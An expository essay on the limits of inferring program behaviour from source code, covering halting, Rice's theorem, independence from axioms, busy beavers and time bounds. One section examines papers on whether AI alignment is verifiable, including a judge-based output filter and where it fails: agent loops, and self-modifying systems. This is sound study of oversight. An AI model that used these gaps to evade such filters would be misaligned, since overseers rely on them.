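# What an agent with limited time can and cannot learn from a program's source code

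## What a program's text settles and what a reader can work out

A program's source code is the finite text of its instructions, in the form people write and read. For an ordinary program, the text and the input together determine everything the program will do. Someone who has both may still be unable to tell whether the program ever stops, or which digit it prints at the end.

Several fields deal with this gap between what the code fixes and what a reader can find out. Computability theory covers which questions a mechanical procedure can answer at all, and complexity theory covers how much time and memory the answers take. Epistemic logic (the formal study of knowledge) and probability theory can describe a reader who has not yet worked out the answer. Decision theory and game theory apply when that reader has to act, sometimes based on the behaviour of a program that is also reading the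 reader's code.

### Programs, steps and halting

The standard mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The program is a finite table of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of state and scanned symbol and specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Applying a rule once is a step, and the input is whatever is on the tape at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* uses a version in which the machine halts when it enters a special halting state, which many programs never reach.

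Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, called a machine "automatic" if its configuration completely determines its motion at each stage. A program's text and input settle the behaviour of such a machine because they fix the starting position of tape, head and state, and every position has exactly one successor, or none if the machine has halted. Turing (1950) compared this with Laplace's idea that the complete state of the universe at one moment would allow a prediction of all later states. He thought prediction was somewhat more practical for machines, because a tiny error about the universe's starting conditions can grow into an enormous one, whereas a machine that moves between definite states is not sensitive in this way.

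If a program contains an instruction to throw a die, its text and ordinary input do not settle the outcome unless the throws are counted as part of the input. Turing remarked that an outside observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of pi looks much the same. He had also put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to untried numbers from the replies already seen. Both remarks are about people who see only the outputs. A reader of the source code can look for the die-throwing instruction and can run the small program on any number.

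### Text and behaviour

Take this five-line program:

```
1  read a whole number n, zero or larger
2  t = 0
3  while n is not 0:
4      t = t + n, then n = n - 1
5  print t
```

On input 4, the program adds 4, 3, 2 and 1 and prints 10. It has five lines and contains a loop, which are properties of its text that anyone can check by looking. A semantic property is a property of the program's input-output behaviour, however the program is written. Examples are printing 10 on input 4 and halting on every input.

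The two come apart easily. Replace lines 2 to 5 with "print n(n+1)/2" and the loop is gone while the behaviour is exactly as before. Change the final 1 in line 4 to a 2, a one-character edit, and the program runs for ever on every odd input: from 3, the value of n goes to 1, then −1, then −3, and never meets 0. Redundant text is common even in tiny programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a four-rule machine that writes 0 and 1 alternately, and two of its four rules never come into use. (The number of steps is a slightly awkward case. The text and input fix it too, but it is not part of the input-output behaviour, and the loop and the formula differ in it.)

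A reader can learn what the edited program does on input 4 by running it, since it prints 6 and stops. On input 3 it never stops, but running it cannot show this, because even after a million rounds the reader cannot rule out that it will stop in the next one. The reader can prove it by noting that subtracting 2 from an odd number always leaves an odd number, so the program never reaches 0, which is even.

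### Proofs and budgets

A proof system makes such arguments exact. It is a formal language with axioms and rules that people can use to state and prove claims about programs, and a machine can check each proof line by line. Two examples are Peano Arithmetic, a set of axioms for the natural numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which is much stronger. A proof system is sound if it proves only true statements.

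If a run halts, its result can be proved in Peano Arithmetic by writing out the steps in order and justifying each by the rule that produced it. The length of this proof, measured in symbols, grows with the length of the run. The argument about odd numbers is valuable because it is a few lines long and covers a run that never ends.

A bounded agent is an agent modelled with a fixed reasoning budget, or time bound. The bound is the most computation steps, or the longest proof, it may use before it must answer or act.

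### Three ways for a settled fact to stay out of reach

The halting problem is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. Turing proved that no single algorithm can do this. A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) surveys such classes across mathematics, including questions about tilings, matrices and groups, and traces the undecidability of each back to the halting problem. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack.

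**Some facts about a single program cannot be proved in a given proof system.** Logicians also call such facts "undecidable", which causes a lot of confusion; "independent of the axioms" is clearer. One of Poonen's examples translates directly into a program that tries every combination of whole numbers in a certain polynomial equation and halts at the first solution. If ZFC is consistent and its theorems about whole numbers are true, there is a specific equation for which ZFC proves neither that a solution exists nor that none does. The program for that equation never halts, because if it found a solution, checking that solution would give a proof in ZFC that one exists.

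So the program runs for ever, but a reader who accepts only ZFC cannot prove it. A reader who also assumes that ZFC is consistent and right about whole numbers can prove it in a few lines. These two facts are compatible because ZFC cannot prove the extra assumption unless ZFC is inconsistent. Independence is always relative to a system, and proving an independent statement requires an axiom that the system cannot prove.

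Suppose that a program can list the axioms of some system and that the system never proves a wrong answer about halting. If the system also proved or refuted every statement of the form "this program halts on this input", an algorithm could solve the halting problem by generating the system's theorems until the proof or refutation appeared. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so some of these statements must be independent of the system, meaning that it neither proves nor refutes them. Poonen adds that there must be infinitely many such statements, because an algorithm could handle a finite number as special cases.

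**Every method takes longer than the budget allows.** In this case, an algorithm can answer every question of this kind and the fact has a proof, but the agent can't finish running the algorithm or find the proof in time. The definition of a computable function puts no limit on time or memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. For some classes of questions, complexity theorists have proved lower bounds on the time any algorithm must take.

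### Why a single fact is never undecidable

Whether one particular program halts is always decidable, in the sense that some algorithm answers the question correctly. One program can print "yes" and stop, and another can print "no" and stop. One of the two is correct, even if nobody knows which. Poonen makes this point in a brief remark, and an appendix to *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper, extends it to any finite list of questions. A list of ν yes-or-no questions has 2^ν possible sets of answers. For each set there is a program that prints it, and one of those programs answers every question correctly.

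This looks like a cheat because the argument shows that a correct program exists but not which one it is, and finding it was the whole difficulty. A reader wants the right answer and a reason to trust it.

Undecidability still constrains someone who deals with programs one at a time if they must fix a method before knowing which program they will get. Once they have a particular program, they may fail to answer a question about it because the proof systems they trust contain no proof, or because they run out of time.

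The same trick can make careless statements about time false. For any single yes-or-no question, one of the two constant programs gives the correct answer almost at once. So "every method takes too long" can't be true of a single fact unless "method" means one that also justifies its answer, which excludes lucky guesses. Proof length is a better measure, because any statement provable in a given system has a shortest proof there, and the length of that proof either fits the budget or does not.

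### A digit of pi

One example will recur. It is a program that anyone can understand on first reading:

```
1  n = 10^100
2  compute pi to enough binary places to settle the n-th
3  print the n-th binary digit after the point
```

The number 10^100, a googol, is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros. Writers on this subject have long favoured the same position in the decimal expansion. For example, *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens by asking the reader to name that digit quickly. The binary version is convenient because the output is either 0 or 1, so the answer to "is it 1?" fully determines it.

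Lack of time is the only obstacle to working out what this program prints, since neither undecidability nor independence prevents it. Pi is computable, and because it is irrational, its binary digits cannot end in an endless run of 0s or of 1s. Line 2 therefore eventually reaches enough precision, and the program halts. Its run, written out, is a proof in Peano Arithmetic of whatever it prints.

How much time? Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe (1996), in *On the Rapid Computation of Various Polylogarithmic Constants*, found a way to compute a binary digit of pi without computing the ones before it. It uses the identity

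$$\pi = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{16^i}\left(\frac{4}{8i+1} - \frac{2}{8i+4} - \frac{1}{8i+5} - \frac{1}{8i+6}\right).$$

Multiplying pi by 2^(n−1) moves the binary point so that the n-th digit comes first after it. The digits to the left of the point no longer matter, so there is no need to compute them. Each early term of the series is a large power of 2 divided by a much smaller number such as 8i+1, and only the remainder affects the fractional part. Repeated squaring finds that remainder quickly without writing out the large power. The later terms shrink so fast that only a few are needed. If the fractional part of the total is below one half, the digit is 0; otherwise it is 1.

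For n = 10^100, the numbers in the remainder calculations stay a few hundred binary digits long, so memory is no obstacle. But about 2.5 × 10^99 terms of the sum need a remainder calculation. A machine that handled 10^30 of them every second would take roughly 8 × 10^61 years.

Actual computations have stopped far short of the googolth binary digit of pi. Sze (2010), in *The Two Quadrillionth Bit of Pi is 0!*, reached position 2 × 10^15. Takahashi (2016) reported the 10^17-th hexadecimal digit, which lies around binary position 4 × 10^17, after a main run and a verification run on 512 nodes of a supercomputer. The googolth binary digit is more than 10^82 times further out.

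This shows that the known methods are hopeless, but not that every method is. Bailey and colleagues wrote that it is widely believed that finding one distant digit of pi is really no easier than finding all the digits before it, but that this is "probably very hard to prove". Their own method uses less memory and is easier to program, but it takes about as long as the best methods for computing all n digits. A short proof that the googolth digit is 1 (or 0) would surprise nearly everyone, but the formula above doesn't rule it out.

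### Uncertainty about what follows

A reader of the pi program is uncertain about its output, but not about any event in the world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using a computer with an input wire and an output wire. An observer who knows the algorithm may be unsure of the output because an unseen coin toss determined the input, and thinking harder will not reveal how the coin fell. Or the observer may be unsure because the machine computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, which the observer could work out by thinking harder but has not. This second kind is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from known facts, such as the output of a known program that has not been run. The googol program takes no input, so uncertainty about its output is entirely logical.

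Standard probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. Let φ be the statement that the googolth binary digit is 1, and suppose φ is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, in the logician's sense that the first cannot hold while the second fails. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an agent that obeys them must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having done any calculation. The theory assumes logical omniscience, which means that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

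Turing wrote in 1950 that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences. He called this assumption very useful but false. He said machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect of them.

The assumption that an agent knows all the consequences of a program's code is unrealistic, and sometimes it is also contradictory. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) points to contradictions that arise when an agent's environment can contain descriptions of the agent. For example, a program could work out what the agent will predict about it and then do the opposite. The agent cannot predict that program correctly, so it cannot know all the consequences of the program's code.

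Someone who has to model an agent that reads code therefore faces a series of questions, roughly in this order:

1. Does the question about the program belong to a class that some algorithm answers?
2. If it does, can the agent get the answer within its budget?
3. How much do existing tools, language models among them, manage to infer from code in practice?
4. How should the model represent an agent that knows the code but not everything that follows from it?
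5. Can the agent estimate the program's behaviour from an argument that falls short of proof?
6. How should it choose an action when the program whose output it does not know is its own?
7. What can agents achieve by reading one another's code before they act?
8. What if one agent's choice depends on knowing that another agent searched for a proof and found none?

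## Checking whether any algorithm can answer the question

Take the question "does this program ever output D?", where D is some fixed output such as the letter D, and a program's output is whatever it has printed when it halts. For one particular program this may be easy. Someone who wants a method for whatever program turns up should first check that such a method can exist. The check is fairly mechanical:

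1. State the question as a class of programs and inputs. Here the class is every program in an ordinary programming language, with no cap on memory, and "ever" means on at least one input.
2. Ask whether the question concerns text or behaviour. If two programs halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs there, must they get the same answer? For "ever outputs D" they must, so this is a semantic property. For "contains the letter D" they need not.
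3. If the question concerns behaviour, look for a reduction from the halting problem, meaning a recipe that turns any question about halting into a question of the class. An algorithm for the class would then settle halting too, and no algorithm does that.

### Why no program decides halting

Suppose a program H did decide halting. H would read the text of a program p and an input x, always stop, and correctly print either "halts" or "runs for ever". Anyone could then use H to write a second program, C:

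```
1  read a program text p
2  run H on program p with input p
3  if H printed "halts", loop for ever
4  if H printed "runs for ever", stop
```

Like any program, C has a finite text, so it can take that text as input. If H prints "halts" about C running on its own text, C goes to line 3 and loops for ever. If H prints "runs for ever", C stops at line 4. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

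Logicians call this argument diagonalisation because it uses the diagonal of a table. The table lists all programs down the side and their texts along the top, in the same order, and each cell shows whether that program halts on that text. The diagonal cells show what each program does when run on its own text. C does the opposite of every diagonal cell, so its row differs from every row in the table, which was supposed to include all programs.

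If H is a real program that always gives an answer, a reader can find out what C does by running H on C, because C does the opposite of whatever H prints. The proof constructs a different C for each candidate H. It doesn't produce a single program that every candidate gets wrong.

(For readers who distrust short proofs about self-reference, Dudenhefner (2026), in *Mechanizing Undecidable Properties of Rewriting Systems using the Rocq Prover*, works through the undecidability of halting for one-tape, two-symbol machines in Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs. Rocq was formerly called Coq.)

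### From halting to behaviour in general

To prove Rice's theorem, take any semantic property S that some programs have and others lack, and let N be a program that loops for ever on every input. Suppose N lacks S. (If N has it, work with the property of lacking S instead, since an algorithm for one is an algorithm for the other.) Some program B has S. Now take any program A and input i, and write a program T:

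```
1  read an input j
2  run A on i and throw its output away
3  run B on j and print the result
```

If A halts on i, line 2 finishes and T behaves exactly like B, so T has S. If A runs forever on i, T never reaches line 3 on any input and behaves exactly like N, so T lacks S. An algorithm that decided S could therefore determine from T's source code whether A halts on i. Nobody has to run T, and writing it takes little time even if A never halts.

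For "ever outputs D", B can be the program that ignores its input and prints D. T then outputs D if A halts on i and outputs nothing if it doesn't. Line 2 has to discard A's output because A might also print D.

### Questions with half an answer

A reader can still confirm a "yes" to this question by running the program for one step on input 0, then for two steps each on inputs 0 and 1, then for three steps each on inputs 0, 1 and 2, and so on. If the program outputs D on some input, this search eventually finds that input; otherwise it runs forever. Logicians call a question semi-decidable if some search confirms every "yes" in this way.

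No search can confirm every "no", because running it alongside the search that confirms every "yes" would decide the question, which no algorithm can do. Someone worried about D can therefore use the search to confirm D, but never to rule it out.

The Rice–Shapiro theorem identifies the semantic properties for which a search can confirm every "yes" answer. If a program has such a property, so does every other program that shares a certain finite set of its input-output pairs, whatever that other program does on other inputs. Roughly, this is because a search that confirms "yes" stops after finite time, so it can observe the program on only finitely many inputs. The search could also study the program's text, but the theorem's proof shows that this does not help in general.

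No finite set of input-output pairs guarantees that a program halts on every input, so no search can confirm that it does. No search can confirm that a program fails to halt on some input, either. The program N has this property but has no input-output pairs, so the empty set of pairs would have to guarantee the property, and then every program would have it, which is false. The same argument shows that no search can confirm "never outputs D".

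| Question about a program | Search for "yes"? | Search for "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| Does its text contain a loop? | yes | yes |
| Does it output D on input 7? | yes | no |
| Does it ever output D? | yes | no |
| Does it halt on every input? | no | no |
| Does it behave like a given program that always halts? | no | no |

### What escapes Rice's theorem

An algorithm can check properties of a program's text, and these can guarantee something about the program's behaviour. In a statically typed language, the compiler (the program that translates source code for the machine) checks the text against rules that prevent any operation from receiving data of the wrong kind. Under these rules, the compiler also rejects some programs that would have run correctly.

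An algorithm can also answer questions with a step limit. For example, anyone can find out whether a program outputs D on input 7 within a million steps by running it on that input for a million steps.

Restricted languages are trickier. Suppose a language only allows loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they begin, so that every program halts. This settles halting, but people tend to assume that it settles everything else. Take any program A and input i again:

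```
1  read a whole number n
2  run A on i for n steps
3  if A halted within those steps, print D; otherwise print 0
```

This program always halts, and the restricted language can express it. It outputs D on some input exactly when A halts on i, so "ever outputs D" is undecidable even for programs guaranteed to halt. The question becomes decidable if there are also only finitely many possible inputs, since a reader can then try them all. It is also decidable for a machine with a fixed amount of memory. A self-contained machine with b bits of memory has at most 2^b configurations, so if it runs for more than 2^b steps, it has repeated one and will loop forever.

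Finally, Rice's theorem applies only to algorithms that always return a correct "yes" or "no", so it doesn't rule out a tool that may also return "don't know". A tool that always returned "don't know" would be useless, but good ones return it much less often, including the tools that prove termination for real programs. A common technique is to replace the exact set of situations a program can reach with a larger set that is easier to describe. If the program doesn't output D in any situation in the larger set, it never outputs D. If it does in at least one, the tool returns "don't know", because the program might not reach that situation. The parity argument about the loop that subtracts 2 works this way, with the odd numbers as the larger set.

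A buyer of software can also demand a proof with each program and check only the proof. The programmer then does the hard work of finding the proof, and can choose a program whose proof is manageable.

### Busy beavers and the halting of single machines

Step 1 of the procedure was to specify a class of programs. Tibor Radó's busy beaver game of 1962 uses very small classes of Turing machines, and people have tried to determine whether every machine in them halts. Let S(n) be the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with n states and two symbols that halts when started on a blank tape.

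No algorithm computes S(n), the largest number of steps any halting n-state machine takes on a blank tape, for every n. If one did, a reader could decide whether any n-state machine halts on a blank tape, which no algorithm can do in general. The reader would run the machine for S(n) steps, and if it were still running, it would never halt. Each value of S(n) is still a fixed number, and the first five are known to be 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870.

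Radó wrote in 1963 that the fourth Busy Beaver value looked "entirely hopeless". Allen Brady, who later proved that value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but proving that none halts later meant showing that every machine still running after that many steps never halts. An online collaboration began work on the proof in 2022 and finished it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

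There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines. The proof builds them up rule by rule and adds a rule only when a run first needs it, so machines that differ only in rules they never use count as one, which leaves 181,385,789. Each goes through a series of "deciders", programs that establish whether the machines in some family halt and pass on the rest. Nearly all the deciders use the larger-set technique. They look for a set of configurations that includes every configuration the machine visits, contains no halting configuration, and has no rule leading out of it.

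None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, so contributors had to write a separate proof for each. One of these machines settles into an endless repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The formal proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

The proof checker Coq checked the whole argument. This takes roughly 10 hours on a standard laptop, according to bbchallenge's July 2024 announcement, *BB(5) = 47,176,870*. In July 2026, contributors finished translating the proof into Lean, another proof checker, and one of them used the AI system Claude for most of the machines, according to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026).

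The six-state case is much harder. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, a tower of powers of 2 whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. By August 2026, fewer than 1,000 six-state machines remained unsettled, according to that month's issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). Some of these are "cryptids", machines that have a compact mathematical description but whose halting is an open and apparently hard problem.

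Researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge have since used a system based on the language model Gemini to find rules for 11 previously unanalysed six-state machines, and checked the rules in Lean. According to the Russian trade-press report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), nobody knows whether any of the 11 halts. The rules let a reader skip huge numbers of steps, but they resemble the Collatz problem, an open question about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. A reader can therefore have an exact and proven account of how a machine works and still be unable to tell whether it halts.

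For some machines with more than five states, the standard axioms cannot settle whether the machine halts. One example generates every proof in ZF (set theory without the axiom of choice) and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, this machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this, because that would prove ZF's consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind. Charlesworth (2014) points out in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* that Gödel's theorem amounts to a statement that a certain proof-searching machine never halts.

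*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes such a machine with 7,910 states. The record for the fewest states was 432 in August 2025. It fell four times in October 2026, reaching 215 on 21 October, and may soon fall again. These numbers come from BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page that volunteers maintain, though it links to a formal verification in Rocq for the 215-state machine.

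The same machine shows that ZF cannot prove the value of S(215). Given that value, one could follow the machine for S(215) steps, see that it had not halted, and conclude that ZF is consistent. BusyBeaverWiki places the smallest n for which ZF cannot prove the value of S(n) between 6 and 215. The same bounds hold for ZFC, since the axiom of choice makes no difference here. Aaronson (2025), in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, suggested that the threshold may be as low as 7, 8 or 9. This is an expert's guess, and nobody is close to proving it.

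### Chaitin's limit on proofs of complexity

The ZF machine was built for the purpose, but Gregory Chaitin found a limit that affects almost every long string of symbols. A string's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity.

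A short program that prints a string proves that the string's complexity is low, but proving that it is high requires ruling out every short program. Chaitin showed in the 1970s that this soon becomes impossible as the claimed complexity grows. For any sound proof system whose proofs a program can list, there is a number L such that the system never proves "the complexity of s is greater than L" for any particular string s.

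The proof uses a small program that goes through all the system's proofs until it finds one showing that some string has complexity greater than L, then prints that string and halts. The program's length is some constant c plus about log₂ L bits to write down L, which is less than L in total when L is large enough. If the search succeeded for such an L, a program shorter than L bits would print a string that the system had proved to need more than L bits, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system never does that, so the search never succeeds.

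Yet nearly all long strings have complexity greater than L. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits but 2^(L+11) strings of L + 11 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of those strings has complexity L or less. If L + 11 coin tosses produce a string, its complexity is more than 99.9% likely to exceed L, but the system will never prove that it does.

This means that a reader of source code cannot prove in the system that a program longer than L bits is the shortest one with its output. The reader may still prove that it isn't, by finding a shorter program with the same output.

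### Mistaking all programs for this program

Compare two statements:

- For every algorithm, there is a program whose halting it fails to decide.
- There is a program whose halting every algorithm fails to decide.

Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. For any single program, some algorithm does give the right answer, because either "print yes" or "print no" is correct. People often wrongly infer from the general result that no algorithm can answer the question for a particular program, usually by arguing "this system is a program, so by Rice's theorem nobody can know whether it will ever output D".

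Fermat's Last Theorem is a good test of that inference. Charlesworth describes a program of fewer than two dozen lines that tries every combination of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and halts if it finds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The question of whether it halts belongs to an undecidable class and stayed open for over 350 years, but undecidability did not cause the delay. Andrew Wiles eventually proved that no such numbers exist, so the program runs for ever.

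The same goes for a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is false. Nobody knows whether it halts. Someone may find a proof next year, or the conjecture may be independent of ZFC, and the undecidability of the halting problem isn't evidence for either. Showing that a proof system can't prove a particular statement takes a separate argument about that statement, like Gödel's for the machine that searches ZF for a contradiction.

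The opposite mistake is to take success with many programs as a sign that a general method is close. The five-state proof settled more than 181 million machines, but its deciders do not settle any of the six-state cryptids.

### Is AI alignment undecidable?

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI models. The paper assumes we already have a "judge", a program that reads an input and the model's output and returns true if the output is acceptable. It mostly sets aside the huge problem of writing a judge that captures human values. It defines a model as aligned if the judge approves its output on every input, and concludes that no algorithm can tell, for an arbitrary model, whether it is aligned.

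The procedure from the start of the section confirms this. The class is all programs, and the property depends only on inputs and outputs and holds for some programs but not others, so Rice's theorem applies. By the Rice–Shapiro theorem, if a model that never answers counts as aligned, a search can confirm misalignment but not alignment. If a model has to answer every input to count as aligned, a search can confirm neither. These results apply to a model's internal goals only insofar as those goals show up in its outputs.

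But this limit applies only to checking arbitrary programs, as Melo and colleagues stress. Developers can choose what to build instead of having to certify whatever program they are given. Melo and colleagues recommend starting from parts with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. For example, a layer of an ordinary neural network always finishes its computation, so a finite stack of layers does too.

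Their simplest construction is a filter around any model that is guaranteed to halt. The filter runs the judge on each output before releasing it, and if the judge rejects the output, the filter releases a substitute that the judge approves. Every released output is therefore acceptable, whatever model is inside. This short proof covers infinitely many systems, including ones built around models that nobody understands. It doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because it relies on how these systems are built and doesn't try to sort all programs into aligned and misaligned.

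The filter is sound, but it slows the system down and, as the paper says, the substitutes may make the system less accurate. The filter also depends entirely on the judge, which checks one output at a time. An agent that calls a model in a loop may never halt, and outputs that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. Melo and colleagues recognise that loops break the guarantee and propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

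They go too far in one claim, that making halting decidable also makes other non-trivial properties decidable. The three-line program, which always halts but may or may not ever print D, is a counterexample if its inputs are unlimited. Their neural-network example avoids the problem because its inputs are fixed at L bits, leaving 2^L cases to try.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite hardware

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that undecidability remains a problem even though real computers are finite. The argument, directed explicitly at Melo and colleagues, relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

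Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns first-order sentences, which are statements built from "for every element", "there is an element", "and", "or", "not" and some relation symbols. A finite structure is a finite set of elements with a definite meaning for each relation symbol, such as a set of dots with arrows between some of them. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide whether a first-order sentence is true in every finite structure, or even list all the sentences for which this holds.

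The proof is another reduction from halting. For each Turing machine M, write a sentence φ describing a complete run of M. Its relations record which symbol is in each square of the tape at each time, where the head is, and which state M is in. The sentence requires the run to start correctly, follow M's rules and reach the halting state. If M halts, its finished run is a finite structure that makes φ true. If M never halts, no finite structure does, and "not φ" is true in all of them. An algorithm for truth in every finite structure would therefore decide halting. (Here again one answer is confirmable. If a sentence is false in some finite structure, a search through larger and larger structures will find it.)

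Gumbau Mezquita accepts that checking one fixed finite structure is decidable. But he argues that a self-modifying system may turn into any finite hardware configuration, so a safety guarantee has to hold across all of them, and that checking them all is undecidable.

The theorem is correct, but it does not show that a real system can't be verified. For any limit on size, there are only finitely many different structures to check, so the undecidability appears only when there is no limit. Self-modification does not remove the limit. A machine that rewrites its own code has to store the new code in its own memory, and if it has b bits of memory, all its future versions are among the 2^b configurations of one finite machine. Its versions could range over all finite structures only if it could acquire more memory without bound.

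Even if it can, Trakhtenbrot's theorem only rules out an algorithm that handles every sentence. Many individual sentences, such as "every element is identical to itself", are provably true in every finite structure. The filter is a more useful example, because the same proof covers hardware of any size that runs it correctly. Gumbau Mezquita states one of his main theorems for a given system and a given specification, and claims that checking this pair across all finite environments is undecidable. But checking one fixed pair is a single yes-or-no question, which cannot be undecidable. The theorem is fine if the system and specification can vary, but then it is about all such pairs and doesn't settle what anyone can prove about a particular one.

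He makes the same mistake in his claim about change over time. He proves, again using Rice's theorem, that under certain conditions no algorithm can tell for every program whether its next self-modification will preserve safety. He infers that only a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing can be certified as safe for ever. As a counterexample, suppose a program is safe if it halts on every input and outputs an even number, and each modification adds 2 to every output, except that 0 becomes 1. A program that always prints 0 is safe but becomes unsafe when modified, and the rule meets the other conditions of his theorem too. But if a program always prints 2, its successors always print 4, then 6, then 8, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, and a one-line induction proves that it stays safe for ever. His inference was supposed to hold for any sequence that meets the conditions,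 so the counterexample applies even though these programs are not generally intelligent.

His objection about time is harder to dismiss, because a check that is possible in principle may still take far too long. Melo and colleagues concede this about their own exhaustive test. If a model's input is only 1,000 bits long, there are about 10^301 inputs to try.

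## Checking whether the answer can be found in time

Whether a program halts within a given number of steps is decidable, because anyone can run it for that many steps and check. But this can take far too long, as can testing a model on every possible input. A limit of 10^100 steps takes only 333 binary digits to write down, and no computer will ever take that many steps.

The agent therefore needs a shortcut, a way to get the answer in far fewer steps than the run itself. Complexity theorists study whether shortcuts exist by asking how an algorithm's running time grows with the length n of its input. Polynomial time means at most about n^k steps for some fixed k. In a lecture on the early days of the field, Aaronson explains that theorists don't ask what 10 million steps can compute because the answer would depend on arbitrary details of the machine. But a bounded agent does have a budget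 like 10 million steps, so someone eventually has to convert the growth rates into actual step counts.

### A diagonal program with a clock

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in the mid-1960s that programs with more time can solve more problems. This is the time hierarchy theorem. The proof takes the contrary program from the halting proof and adds a clock. Call the result K:

```
1  read a program text p; let n be its length
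2  run p on input p, but give up after n^3 steps of work
3  if p halted in that time and printed 0, print 1
4  otherwise print 0
```

K always halts, and the number of steps it takes is roughly proportional to n³. Suppose a program Q printed the same output as K on every input and never took more than c·n² steps, for some constant c.

K runs Q more slowly than Q runs on its own, because K has to look up Q's rules and keep count of the steps. *Lecture 5* (Rao, 2024) uses a simulator that needs about C·T·log T steps to run T steps of Q, where C depends on Q but not on the input. With T = c·n², this number of steps grows more slowly than n³, so the clock is long enough once n is large. If Q's text is too short, we can lengthen it with comments, which don't change what Q does.

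When K runs on this padded text, Q finishes within the time limit, so K prints 1 if Q printed 0 and 0 if Q printed anything else. Their outputs differ on this input, so no such Q exists.

The same proof works for other pairs of time bounds r(n) and t(n), as long as r(n)·log r(n) grows more slowly than t(n) and a program can compute t(n) in about t(n) steps. If t(n) takes too long to compute, K can't set its clock, and the theorem can fail. University of Waterloo's *Time Complexity* mentions an extremely fast-growing function f for which 2^f(n) steps solve no more problems than f(n) steps do.

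The theorem implies that no forecaster can predict every program much faster than running it, though a speedup by a fixed factor is often possible, for instance with a faster computer. A forecaster that took n² steps to report what any program would print after n³ steps could forecast K, and would then be the impossible Q. But the proof only shows that each fast program fails on some inputs, and the input it constructs is a padded copy of that program's own text. It doesn't show whether some other program has a shortcut.

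### The complexity of halting within t steps

The question "does program p halt on input x within t steps?", with t written in binary, is complete for exponential time. This means that an algorithm can answer it in exponential time, and that every other yes-or-no problem solvable in exponential time translates quickly into it. The algorithm runs p for up to t steps, and t is less than 2^k if it has k binary digits. The translation takes a program that solves the other problem, changes it to halt only if the answer is yes, and uses a bound on its running time as t. The bound may be exponentially large, but its binary form is short.

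The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a program halts within t steps could be used to solve all of these problems in polynomial time, so no such algorithm exists. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions.

If t is instead written as a row of t strokes, running the program takes time polynomial in the length of the input. The run takes as many steps as before, but the input is now at least t symbols long.

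### A counter and a cellular automaton

Here is a program that takes far too long to run:

```
1  c = 0
2  while c is not 2^100 - 1: c = c + 1
3  print c
```

A long running time is no evidence that a program's output is hard to find. This counter needs about 1.27 × 10^30 rounds, which would take around 40 trillion years at a billion rounds a second. But anyone reading the code can tell what it prints, because the loop can only end when c is 2^100 − 1, and c reaches that value by going up by 1 from 0.

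Rule 30 works on an endless row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black, and takes its left neighbour's colour otherwise. A program that starts with a single black cell, applies the rule 2^100 times and prints the colour of the centre cell is about as short as the counter. But running it directly takes roughly 10^60 cell updates, which is more than 10^43 years at a billion updates a second, and nobody knows a way to skip most of those updates.

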